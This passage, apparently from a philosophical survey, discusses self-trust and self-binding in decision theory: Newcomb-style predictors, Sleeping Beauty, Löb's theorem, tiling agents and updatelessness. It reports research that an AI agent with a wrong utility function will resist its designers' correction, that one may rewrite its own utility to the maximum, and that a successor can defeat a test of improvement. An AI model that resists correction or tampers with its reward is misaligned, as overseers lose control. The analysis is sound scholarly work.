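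This relationship holds much more widely. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that an ex ante optimal plan always survives when a forgetful agent divides her credence as the driver does and treats each choice as controlling only itself. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) later proved that a plan survives if and only if its value, as judged in advance, does not slope upwards in the direction of any single action. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates this theorem. The best plan meets the condition, but so can a plan that is only better than those close to it, or even one that is worse than those close to it, because the slope can be zero there too.

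Piccione and Rubinstein describe a forgetful agent who would do best to go right twice, but who has no reason to change either choice alone if she expects to go left both times. She is stuck like the agent who presses the red button twice because she expects to have pressed red before. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, found that an agent may have reason to abandon even the best plan if her confusions are less tidy, for example if she recognises the first exit when she reaches it but can't tell at the second which of the two it is.

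Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal decision theorist who remembers everything but faces a predictor could recover the best policy in the same way. In Newcomb's problem, she might suspect that she is a simulation the predictor is running to decide whether to fill the box. If she gives this a credence of 1/2, taking one box is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both, even though she counts only what her act causes.

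Suppose the predictor is right only 75% of the time. She can imagine that he tosses a coin, simulates her if it lands tails, and fills the box at random if it lands heads. She might then be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulation. If she thinks these equally likely, taking one box is still better by about $332,667.

How far this extends depends on how the predictor's behaviour, or another person's, varies with the agent's policy. All the positive results below assume that she may randomise and that, once everyone's policies are fixed, the choices are statistically independent.

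| How others' policies depend on hers | What CDT can permit, given suitable beliefs about where she is |
|---|---|
| They are exact copies of her | Every ex ante optimal policy |
| By a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients | Every ex ante optimal policy, if she imagines that they run a fixed number of simulations of her |
| By any differentiable function, so that a small change in her policy has a smooth effect on theirs | Every ex ante optimal policy, though her beliefs about being one of the others may have to vary with her policy |
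| By a function that is continuous but not differentiable | Policies that come as close as we like to the ex ante optimal ones, if she imagines better and better approximations |
| By a function that jumps | In at least one problem, not the ex ante optimal policy, whatever reasonable beliefs she has |

When the value of a policy, as judged in advance, is differentiable, CDT permits a policy exactly when that value does not slope upwards from it towards any single action.

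The negative result depends on which beliefs count as reasonable. Cooper and colleagues require that an agent who might have an exact copy give some credence to being that copy and think that choosing an act makes the copy more likely to choose it. She must also give no credence to being in situations that can't arise under her policy, and her beliefs about where she is must not depend on what she wants. They prove that, under these conditions, some decision problem has a single best policy that CDT never permits.

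Their own main example shows how little even a positive result may settle. Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea chooses once. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories and chooses twice, and if she defects either time, it counts as defecting. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only Theodora cooperates and 0 if only Dorothea does. The twins think alike, but Theodora is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability

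F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea can account for this by imagining that Theodora, each time she wakes, runs three simulations of Dorothea and follows the majority with probability 5/6. There are then six simulations and one real Dorothea, so her credence that she is a simulation is 6/7. With these beliefs, CDT permits three policies. One is to cooperate with probability 0.88, which is the best possible policy and is worth about 2.19. Another is never to cooperate, which is worth about 2.08. The third is to cooperate with probability 0.36, which is the worst possible policy and is worth about 1.68. If she already expects to follow one of these policies, CDT gives her no reason to switch.

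An earlier self who knows only that Dorothea is a careful causal decision theorist with the right beliefs therefore can't count on her to follow the best policy. It is also doubtful whether she should hold these beliefs. The driver really doesn't know which exit he is at, but nobody has told Dorothea that she may be a simulation in her sister's head. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify with anything that will act exactly as she does, and they say openly that they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies. A causal decision theorist who is sure she is the real Dorothea, as Schwarz was sure of being the real victim of blackmail, will defect.

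### Sleeping Beauty and Sunday's commitment

These results favour a particular way of dividing credence among situations that an agent can't tell apart. Philosophers have used the example of Sleeping Beauty to argue about whether it is right. Experimenters put her to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. How confident should she be, on waking, that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads, and the same method gives the driver's credence of 3/5.

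Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, turns this into a choice. Each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday she can see that, if she always buys at a price of £x, she can expect

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − (3/2)x

She would like her later selves to buy at any price below £2/3. The highest price they will pay depends on both their credence and their decision theory.

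| | Thirder | Halfer |
|---|---|---|
| CDT: takes her other choice as given | £2/3 | £1/2 |
| EDT: expects to choose the same way each time | £4/5 | £2/3 |

The thirder who follows EDT pays too much for the same reason that the driver wanted to reset both exits. She gives extra credence to tails because it involves two wakings, then doubles her expected winnings on tails because she would buy twice. The halfer who follows CDT makes neither adjustment and refuses coupons that Beauty would want on Sunday.

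Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves that a thirder who follows CDT does as well as Sunday's plan whenever her total winnings are the sum of what she wins at each waking. Halfers who follow EDT also match the plan in this case, and Rachael Briggs argued that bookmakers can't exploit them. But Conitzer found bets that do, in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017). The problem arises when Beauty's decision on one piece of information is also evidence about her decision on another. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfers by arguing that CDT is the wrong theory for this problem.

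Armstrong tries to get the right price without assigning any credence to heads. He assumes that Beauty can commit herself on Sunday to what she will do when she wakes. She commits her later selves to paying up to £2/3 if they all want money for the same cause, or up to £1/2 if she cares about the average gain of the selves who wake. The assumption does not cover later selves who want something different or don't remember the commitment. The drug erases only her memory of Monday, so a commitment made on Sunday still holds on Tuesday, but one made on Monday would not.

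This works for Beauty only because she remembers Sunday. It also overlooks the difference between binding a later self and trusting her. Armstrong supports his assumption by noting that people can leave money in escrow, make public promises or rewrite their own motives, or can "just decide" to be consistent and make the effort. The first three change the later self's situation or desires, but just deciding changes neither, and she may still ask why she should follow what someone decided on Sunday.

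Armstrong needs more than commitment for a version with no Sunday. Experimenters create one person after heads and two after tails, and nobody existed beforehand who could have committed them to anything. He adds the principle that agents who face the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, should decide alike however they came to face them. The newly created people should therefore act as though an earlier Beauty had committed them. He defends this by imagining that Beauty has forgotten everything before Monday and can pay to have her memories briefly restored while she decides. It seems she shouldn't pay, because nothing she could remember would affect which choice is best.

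If that is right, the commitment did not make £2/3 the correct price. A Beauty who has forgotten Sunday should pay it too, and her reason must come from the structure of the problem she faces now. Armstrong's principle implies that her answer should match that of someone who was committed, but it does not explain why that person's answer was right for her.

His general theory comes closer to giving her a reason of her own. A *self-confirming linking*, as he defines it, is a belief about how two agents' decisions are related that comes true whenever both hold it. "We will both decide the same way" is an example, because two identical Beauties who believe it will reason alike and so decide alike. An agent who follows his theory accepts such a belief about herself and anyone else who would accept it too, and then chooses what is best given that belief.

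Armstrong points out, however, that a causal decision theorist can also be seen as accepting a self-confirming belief, that the other agent will choose as though their decisions were independent. Two Beauties who believe this will also be right. He recommends the first belief because its followers gain from it, and does not claim that it is the ideal theory. The gain is clear on Sunday, but a Beauty who wakes with no memory of Sunday, and who already regards her other choice as settled, could be moved by it only if she cared about her point of view on Sunday.

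## Trusting a later self whose choices cannot be foreseen

In most of the problems so far, the earlier self could work out in advance what her later self ought to do. The traveller knows in the desert that the best policy is to pay $1,000, and the absent-minded driver can calculate his 2/3 in the bar. Suppose instead that the man who finds the traveller wants her to play a chess match for him in the city tomorrow, rather than pay him. He will take her there only if he expects her to play as well as she can. She is a strong player, but she can't tell him which moves she will make, because she would have to do tomorrow's thinking now. A device that forced her to play moves chosen in the desert wouldn't help, because she would soon lose the game.

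In their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff made the *Vingean principle* (named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge) a requirement for any theory of trust. As Demski and colleagues put it, the principle is that such a theory must allow for an agent who can't predict what the agent she trusts will do. She has to base her trust on more abstract reasoning about what the other agent is like. If an earlier self can already compute every later choice, the later self has no reasoning left to do, so there is none to trust.

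### Knowing that a proof exists

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that act only on proof, and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb got in their way. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, explains the difficulty with a machine that may act only once it has proved some sentence A. To save time, the machine builds an assistant that reasons in exactly the same formal system and reports when it has proved A. The assistant reports success, but the machine still can't act. It has learned only that A has a proof in the system. To get from there to A, it needs the principle

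if the system proves A, then A

Löb showed that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if A is provable, then A is true" only for sentences A that it can already prove. The argument relies on Gödel's result that no such system can prove its own consistency. If the system proves the principle for A, then adding "not A" gives a larger system that can prove A has no proof in the original one. This amounts to the larger system proving its own consistency, which by Gödel's result only an inconsistent system can do. So "not A" contradicts the original system, which must therefore prove A.

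The machine has to check the assistant's proof line by line, although it knows it will find no mistake. It can't trust its own reasoning either, so if it proves that it could prove A, but the proof would be astronomically long, it can't act on A. A later self who acts only on proof is in the assistant's position. Her earlier self would like to conclude that whatever she does will be right, without first finding out what she will do, but Löb's theorem prevents this. The earlier self could reason in a stronger system that proves her later self's system sound, but the later self, with only the weaker system, could not trust the self after her in the same way.

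We can remove part of the difficulty by letting the machine act on a proof that A is provable, as well as on a proof of A. Weaver describes two cases that this doesn't cover. The machine may prove that it can prove A(n) for each number n, but need a proof that A(n) holds for every n. Or it may prove "either A is true or I can prove A", when it could act on either half alone but not on the whole statement. No consistent system of this kind can handle the first case in general, because it could then prove its own consistency.

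Weaver avoids the problem by adding the notion of an *assertible* sentence, roughly one that has a perfect justification. The enlarged system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, but it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". If the arithmetic it starts from is sound, it never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, so we can safely let the machine act on assertible sentences. But we have to supply this guarantee ourselves, because the machine can't conclude that whatever is assertible is true.

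This problem extends beyond machines that prove theorems. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and philosophy, become inconsistent once they include sentences that refer to themselves. It proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

People usually act on good evidence rather than proof, and so do agents who maximise expected utility. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities, but he didn't show that agents who reason this way would trust their later selves. Demski and colleagues set out to show this for updateless agents, in what they call mathematical sketches.

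### Having no wish to interfere

They define one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. The two may be the same person at different times, and the definition always refers to a particular set of possible modifications. A set of properties *tiles*, like a tile that repeats across a floor, if an agent who has them is not motivated to change them in her later selves. By this definition of trust, a traveller who buys the $50 device doesn't trust her later self, while one who sees no advantage in it, even for free, does.

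The simplest of their theorems concerns UDT 1.1, under which the agent chooses a whole policy at once. They assume that the world is fair, in the sense that a policy's value depends only on how the agent behaves after any modifications have taken effect. For every policy that includes a self-modification, there is then another with the same outward behaviour and no modification. Their example is a robot that only pretends to use a soldering iron on its own circuits. The traveller's equivalent is to spend $50 on an empty box and then pay the driver of her own accord. The two policies are worth the same, so UDT 1.1 never ranks the policy with the working device above every policy without one. (She does better still if she keeps her $50.)

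The fairness assumption can easily fail. Suppose the driver is very bad at reading faces but can tell a working device from an empty box. He will leave behind an honest traveller who hasn't bought the device, although she would have paid him. Even a traveller who follows UDT 1.1 perfectly then has reason to bind herself, whether or not she doubts her later self.

Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with the theorem for a different reason. An agent who follows UDT 1.1 makes a single choice that covers every situation, so it never has to trust a later self to choose. If the chess player followed UDT 1.1, she would have to settle her reply to every possible position before she left the desert, which no real player could do.

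Under UDT 1.0, she chooses one response at a time, so she may fail to coordinate with herself, as in the experiment with the red and green buttons. If she is 80% sure on her first turn that she will press red on her second, the best she can expect is $4. If she could press green now and force herself to press green later, she would be sure of $10, so she would pay almost $6 for a device that forced the second press.

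Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming *policy coordination*. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each act it prescribes must also look at least as good to her as the act she would actually take. Suppose she strictly preferred to modify herself in some situation. Fairness implies that a policy with the same outward behaviour but no self-modification would be as good as hers overall. Coordination then implies that the act this policy prescribes in that situation would look at least as good to her as modifying herself, which contradicts her strict preference.

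This proof does little to explain why she trusts herself, because the theorem assumes, in effect, that she thinks her own decisions are good. Demski and colleagues themselves call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". The theorem does establish that, in a fair world, a follower of UDT 1.0 wants a commitment device only if she expects her separate choices to work against one another.

### Knowing the rule but not the move

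Their third theorem comes closer to the chess player's situation. She is certain that she will follow UDT 1.0 tomorrow, but she needn't know what it will recommend. The theorem covers only devices that fix one response to one situation and don't set off further modifications. Suppose she could buy one that would force her to exchange queens if a certain position came up. The argument that she has no reason to want it goes as follows:

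1. Forcing the exchange is worth exactly as much as behaving the same way now and exchanging queens later without the device. This is the fairness assumption again, applied to single acts.
2. That can't be worth more than the best combination of a present act and a later move.
3. She expects at least as much from choosing the best present act and later making *whichever move belongs to the best combination*, even if she doesn't know which move that is. Demski and colleagues call this assumption *faith in joint argmax*. (The argmax is the option with the highest value.)
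4. The move that belongs to the best combination is also the one that UDT 1.0 would pick if it considered only her response to that position. This is the assumption of *action coordination*.
5. She already knows that she will make the move UDT 1.0 picks, so supposing that she will do so doesn't change what she expects from her present act.

So she gains nothing from the device, and she has established this by reasoning about her rule without knowing her move. Action coordination does not hold in every situation. With the two buttons, it holds only if she thinks the probability that she presses green on the other turn is more than one third. An earlier version of the theorem assumed that learning one of her responses would never change which other response was best. That assumption would have excluded the button case entirely, because the best button on one turn always depends on which one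 she presses on the other.

The third step is hard for her to satisfy. It fails if she thinks that exchanging queens would give her a 60% chance of winning but expects only a 55% chance from whatever move she picks tomorrow, because she sometimes miscalculates. She then has a reason to buy the device. A perfect reasoner would not have this problem, because the best move must be at least as good as the exchange. But if the best move would in fact win 70% of the time, the chess player has to expect at least a 70% chance without knowing what the move is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

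The assumption also allows a player to be overconfident in her later self. If she is sure that tomorrow's move will win 90% of the time, she satisfies the assumption and won't use the device, which may be a mistake. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which an agent doesn't want to interfere with her later self, but doesn't show that her confidence is justified. The test of self-recommendation has a similar limit, since a bad rule such as Maximin can pass it.

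The agent must also have expectations about her own expectations, and the known methods for doing this consistently need more computing power than any real agent has. Demski and colleagues hope to replace these assumptions with a theory of *logical induction*, which Garrabrant and others developed for agents who haven't had time to work out everything their beliefs imply. Such an agent assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as she thinks longer. When Demski and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved a tiling theorem for agents of this kind, partly because an updateless agent relies on her prior, and the early beliefs of an agent using logical induction can be almost arbitrary.

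*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* makes some progress with the third step. If the chess player's expectation falls short by five percentage points, as in the example, the device is worth at most five points to her, because the later steps don't magnify the error. If she faces the same choices repeatedly and learns how they turn out, her average error tends to zero. The proof assumes that what she does in one situation is independent of what she does in another, which is awkward for an updateless theory because such correlations are often the reason for adopting one. She can avoid this assumption by accepting a weaker guarantee or by regularly trying different options. But she still needs many rounds to learn, and some situations, such as being stranded in the desert, are unlikely to happen to the same person more than once.

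These results support trusting the later self without binding her if the agent lives in a fair world, is certain that she will follow her rule, coordinates well with herself and expects her later reasoning to do at least as well as any act she could force now. A traveller who owes $1,000 can easily meet the last condition because she can already see the answer. That expectation is much harder to justify for the chess player, who has to trust reasoning she can't foresee.

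### Whether the later self will want the same thing

The chess player must also expect that she will still want to win tomorrow. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that intelligent agents will tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's later selves pursue it too. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when this argument succeeds.

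At each step, the agent acts and may rewrite either its policy or its utility function. It gets a utility between 0 and 1 at every step, and it multiplies utility *n* steps away by γ^*n*, where γ is between 0 and 1. Its expected total is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. Whether it preserves its goals depends on how it values the future.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Assumes its later acts will come from | What it does if it can modify itself |
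|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Its present policy (the result is the same if it foresees its changes) | Gives itself goals that any outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present policy, even if it changes that policy | Is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goals | The policy it will have after any change | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present goals |

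"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" gives the example of a program that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and is rewarded for winning. The program discovers a bug that lets it redefine its utility as 1, whatever happens. A hedonistic program uses the bug, because it evaluates the future with the utility function it will have then, and so expects the maximum however badly it plays. A realistic program evaluates the future with its current utility function, which rewards winning. It leaves the bug alone because it predicts that a later self with constant utility would lose games.

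Ulysses reasons like the realistic agent when he has himself tied to the mast. A hedonistic Ulysses would have looked forward to being content on the island, and an ignorant one would have made the naive choice. So the agent that preserves its goals is a sophisticated chooser that also has control over its later desires.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, each act it performs will be as good by its original goals as the one its original policy would have chosen, whatever policies it later adopts. It therefore never needs to protect itself from its later selves. However, the setting also removes the usual reasons for an agent to seek such protection. Because the agent discounts by the same proportion at each step, it falls under Strotz's harmony case. And what it observes can depend on what it has done, but not on how it has modified itself,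 which excludes a driver who reads a traveller's disposition in her face. If everything that happens to an agent depends only on its past acts and on chance, the best policy never requires an act that looks bad when the time comes. But in Parfit's desert, a realistic agent that followed CDT would buy the device, like anyone else who follows CDT.

The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent actually reaches, so she might adopt a policy under which she would act badly in others. This does no harm unless someone can predict what she would do in those situations, in which case it can matter a great deal. For example, a victim who would refuse to pay blackmail is seldom blackmailed, because potential blackmailers predict her refusal.

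An agent can rely completely on later selves that keep its goals, but that isn't always good for everyone else. If the designers of a realistic agent gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its goals to change as it learned, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

### Small mistakes

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always finds the act with the highest expected utility. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if it comes close but may fall short by a small amount ε. If it can't modify itself and never falls short by more than ε in any situation, its mistakes stay that small. If it can modify itself, then by step *t* its expected future utility may have fallen below what its original policy would have achieved by as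 much as

the smaller of ε/γ^(t − 1) and 1/(1 − γ)

The reason is discounting. At the start, the agent multiplies a loss at step *t* by γ^(t − 1), so a large loss that is far enough away looks smaller than ε, and the agent may accept a change that leads to it. Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01. The possible loss is about 0.1 after 22 steps and about 1 after 44. After 66 steps the agent could lose 10, which is everything it could still get, because a loss of 10 that far away is discounted to slightly less than 0.01.

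Tětek and colleagues present this as a worst case and don't claim that every such agent will decline this way. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. Even then, the agent hasn't done badly by its original standard, because it has lost at most ε after discounting. The loss matters to anyone who cares about step 67 for its own sake, especially if the designers never considered the future less important and had the agent discount it only because planning far ahead was too difficult.

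Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous than careless choice. Suppose the agent always chooses perfectly according to its own beliefs and goals, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. With γ at 0.9, its expected future utility can fall short by up to 0.2, however many times it modifies itself. If its probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01, the limit is about 1.65. These losses are larger than the careless agent's at first, but they don't grow, because an agent that chooses perfectly makes only changes that look harmless according to its nearly correct beliefs and goals. An earlier self might therefore do better to rely on a later self who is consistently a little wrong than on one who is nearly always right but sometimes careless about how she modifies herself.

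An agent that knew it was careless would presumably be more reluctant to modify itself, but Tětek and colleagues leave this as an open question. They point out that in their model such knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent would be just as likely to err when thinking about its own carelessness.

### Checking each change

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, classes these theorems as conditional results about idealised agents. It adds that if a changed agent chooses its own successors, we have to check again whether the guarantees for the original still hold. An earlier self who didn't want to rely on trust might therefore require every later change to pass a test.

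Moser, Frolov and colleagues prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) that no test can correctly decide, for every proposed change to an agent, whether the change is an improvement. The test must always finish and answer yes or no, but whether a change is an improvement may depend on everything the changed agent would ever do. Given any test, they construct a proposed successor that first runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test approves it and well if the test rejects it, so either answer is wrong. The same construction also rules out a procedure that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, and a test that tosses coins and errs at most a third of the time.

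This rules out a test that approves all the improvements and nothing else. A test that approves only changes it can prove to be good will never approve a bad one, but it will miss some good ones. Moser and colleagues also show that we can have both guarantees if we limit how long the test runs each candidate and how many candidates it considers. The guarantees then apply only to a score the test can compute within those limits. They construct a series of changes in which every step raises this score and lowers the agent's real performance.

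A test that the earlier self fixes in advance is also a form of binding, and like other forms it can rule out good choices along with bad ones. The man in the desert wants the traveller to play for him because she will see things at the board that neither of them can see now. If she may make only moves that pass a test they write tonight, she will avoid some blunders but also miss any good move that the test wrongly rejects.

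## From which earlier viewpoint should the policy be judged?

Every view that lets an earlier viewpoint decide what the later self should do has the problem that the earlier self knew less. Similarly, a test of chess moves can only be as good as its writers' knowledge of chess when they wrote it. An agent also has many earlier viewpoints, and they can disagree.

### Acting as if one had updated

In counterfactual mugging, paying is the best policy before the coin lands and a pure loss afterwards. Demski and colleagues describe a version with another viewpoint in between. The coin may be biased, and the agent initially considers every degree of bias equally likely. The predictor lets her watch some demonstration flips before the toss that counts. He asks her for $10 if that toss lands heads, and she can win $100 if it lands tails.

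Whether she should take the demonstration flips into account depends on what the predictor considers when the final toss lands tails. Suppose he asks only what she would have done after the flips she actually saw. If those flips lead her to give heads a probability of *h*, a policy of paying after them is worth

(1 − h) × $100 − h × $10 = $100 − $110h

This is positive if *h* is below 10/11, so she should estimate the bias from the flips, as anyone else would, and pay only if *h* is below that threshold. After eight heads in a row, the probability of another is 9/10, and paying is worth $1. After ten in a row, it is 11/12, and paying loses about 83 cents.

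Now suppose that the predictor averages over all the flips she might have seen. If the final toss lands tails, he gives her $100 with a probability equal to the total probability that she would pay. For any run of flips that she had a probability *r* of seeing, being willing to pay after that run raises her chance of getting the $100 by *r* if the final toss lands tails. Her prior probability of tails is one half, so her willingness to pay gains her *r* × $50 in expectation and costs her at most *r* × $10. She should therefore pay no matter which flips she sees, even a hundred heads in a row.

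Demski and colleagues conclude that an agent who follows UDT 1.1 acts as if she had updated on the flips exactly when the predictor's own reasoning takes them into account. To generalise this, they divide the value of a response φ according to what the agent might observe:

E(U | φ) = the sum, over all observations *o*, of P(o | φ) × E(U | φ, o)

If φ is her response to one observation and affects almost nothing except what happens after that observation, she will make the same choice as an agent who had updated, as she did with Dai's urn.

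One simple option is for the agent always to judge the policy by her earliest beliefs. The policy that is best by those beliefs will have her learn from experience wherever they imply that learning is useful, but they may be badly wrong.

### How far back?

Demski illustrates the danger with a world ruled by lizards, who reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. Suppose an agent's prior gives a probability of one half to her ending up there rather than on Earth. If she ends up on Earth, and the lizards' reward is larger than what the mugger offers, UDT requires her to refuse him for the sake of a world she now knows she is not in. Few people would start with that prior, but an agent needs a broad prior to learn what her world is like, and a broad prior gives some probability to many strange worlds.

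Demski also imagines a mugger who comes back every week forever to ask for $100, always because of the same coin toss, which the agent lost. If the coin had landed the other way, he would have given her $10,000 each week, provided she would pay after losing. By her prior, the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first, so under UDT she keeps paying. Demski expects that many people who would pay at first would feel foolish after paying $10,000. He considers requiring an agent to update on every fact eventually, which would make her stop at some point, but he does not firmly endorse this. A strict updateless theorist can answer that nothing relevant has changed since the first week. If so, anyone who thinks the hundredth payment is foolish has a reason to doubt the first.

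Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, asks how far back an agent should go to judge her policy. Wyeth spent a week talking to updateless decision theorists and found that they disagreed. Some would go back to before the agent existed, in case someone examined her program when deciding whether to create her. At that point she would know only what pure reason could tell her about the universe. Wyeth objects that a prior that captures nothing about reality is just a mistaken belief. People who update can start with different priors and still come to agree as the evidence builds up, but an updateless agent may act on her first mistakes forever.

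She could instead start from a time when she already knew the basic facts about her world, but then it is not obvious why she shouldn't make her commitments at that time. Wyeth argues that nobody can think through every possible commitment at once, so an agent has to work out later what it would have been good to commit to. On this account, updatelessness is partly a theory about agents with limited time to think, which raises the question of whether they should also keep their early beliefs about mathematics.

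### Facts learned by thinking

Suppose the mugger uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, he asks the agent for money, and if it is odd, he rewards her provided she would have paid had it been even. Until she works out the digit, she thinks the two equally likely, and paying is the better policy. Once she finds that it is even, paying is a pure loss. An updateless agent apparently ought to treat the calculation like a coin toss and pay. But she can't just set her calculations aside, because she needs to calculate to choose a policy, and she might compute the digit in the process.

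Garrabrant gives another reason why this case is harder in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017). In the usual models, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only by observing the world, so she can write down a response to everything she might see for her later selves to follow blindly. If she also learns by thinking, her later selves will be cleverer than she is. She can't list a response to every result they might reach, so she has to choose a program for them to run without fully understanding what it will do.

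One proposal is to let the agent choose her policy with a small, fixed amount of computation. The result of any calculation that exceeds this limit counts as an observation, and her policy specifies how to respond to it. Garrabrant pointed out that many agents would do this anyway. If an agent gains computing power over time and can rewrite herself, an early self with little power chooses the program that a later, more powerful self will run. The later self is therefore the early agent's successor, just as Son of CDT is the successor of a causal decision theorist. She is also the early agent's updateless version, because she follows a policy chosen before the harder calculations were done.

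If Garrabrant is right, binding a later self and being updateless are equivalent in this setting. The successor may still be a bad one, because the early self needs a decision rule for choosing it. If that rule is CDT, the result is Son of CDT, with its odd exception for early predictors.

Wei Dai, who had made a similar proposal in 2011, worried about how long the early self should think before choosing. If she thinks too little, her probabilities will be unreliable and she may choose a terrible policy, but if she thinks for too long, she may learn things she would have done better to ignore, such as the digit of pi or what a rival will demand. Dai also foresaw an arms race in which several people are building such agents and each has a reason to let theirs think a little less than would otherwise be best, so that it commits before the others do.

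Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) shows how an agent's decisions in particular cases depend on when she picks her policy. The agent reasons by logical induction. She picks a policy early, then keeps thinking and does what the policy prescribes for the beliefs she reaches. She pays the mugger as long as the digit is too hard to compute before she picks her policy. If she picked it sooner, she would also pay when the digit is easier to compute, but she would be choosing with cruder beliefs.

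Choosing early also helps in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what he has predicted. If she works this out before deciding, she has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. But if she picks her policy while the predictor can still follow her reasoning, he can foresee it, so her best policy is to take one box. Demski calls choosing early a "dirty trick", because it works only if the agent chooses after her beliefs have become sensible and before she learns whatever she ought to disregard. Demski has no principled way to find that moment. Once chosen, the policy is also locked in, unless it happens to allow for its own improvement.

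Wyeth thinks the danger is much greater here than with beliefs about the world, since an agent may follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. "I just would not build a robot that way," Wyeth writes. The suggested alternative is Son of EDT, an agent that uses EDT and everything it currently knows to choose its future policy. It should do well against any predictor it has anticipated. But if it can rewrite itself from the start, it may do so while it still knows almost nothing. Wyeth admits this and replies that it is unsafe to give any new agent the means to modify itself. That is sensible, but it means somebody else has to decide when the agent knows enough.

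### Which acts should depend on what she learns?

Martín Soto, who has worked on the problem with Demski, argues that it doesn't help for the agent to learn everything she can and only then decide which facts to use. That decision would depend on all of those facts, so a rival could still exploit what she had learned. To prevent this, she has to decide beforehand which of her acts may depend on which facts, and she can only base that decision on her prior. Agents with different priors will decide differently, so Soto concludes that no rule can determine what every agent should take into account regardless of her prior.

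Yudkowsky replied that he did not recognise updatelessness in this picture of agents afraid to learn. An updateless agent, he wrote, responds to new information in the way her past self would have wanted. Learning something never puts her in conflict with her past self, so she has no need to avoid information unless someone goes out of his way to punish her for having it. Soto agreed, and conceded that he might have caricatured such agents. His point was about whether her acts should *vary* with the information. If they do, she can respond well to what she learns, but others may be able to exploit how she responds. Yudkowsky seems to be right that she can safely learn, but Soto's difficulty remains, because what her past self would have wanted still depends on what that self believed.

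The difficulty is most serious when agents can predict one another. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other does best to swerve, so each wants to throw hers out first. If both do, they crash. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo calls this a *commitment race*. Being first means committing before one learns what the other will do, rather than committing earlier by the clock. An agent might learn this just by thinking about her opponent, so she has a reason to commit before she has thought very much. When Kokotajlo first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself.

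Yudkowsky thinks that only agents who give in to commitments will get caught in such races. Suppose two people have $10 to divide, and one of them demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if the other refuses. Yudkowsky considers $5 fair, so in the other person's place he would accept with probability slightly less than 5/6. The person making the demand would then get, on average, slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so she gains nothing by making it, however early she commits to it.

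This works well against someone who is only trying to get more than her share. But if she sincerely believes that $6 is her fair share and won't take less, they will both get nothing slightly more than one time in six. Soto thinks agents may well start with different ideas of fairness, and knows of no convincing argument that they will come to agree. Yudkowsky says he was describing properties that a solution should have, and that he could not derive one from first principles.

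### Possibilities the earlier self never considered

An earlier self can also fail to think of a possibility, which is different from thinking it unlikely. Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) what an updateless agent should do when such a possibility occurs to her later. In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. As far as she knows, he always foresees what she would do and makes his best response. Her best policy is to dare whatever he does, because he will foresee this and swerve.

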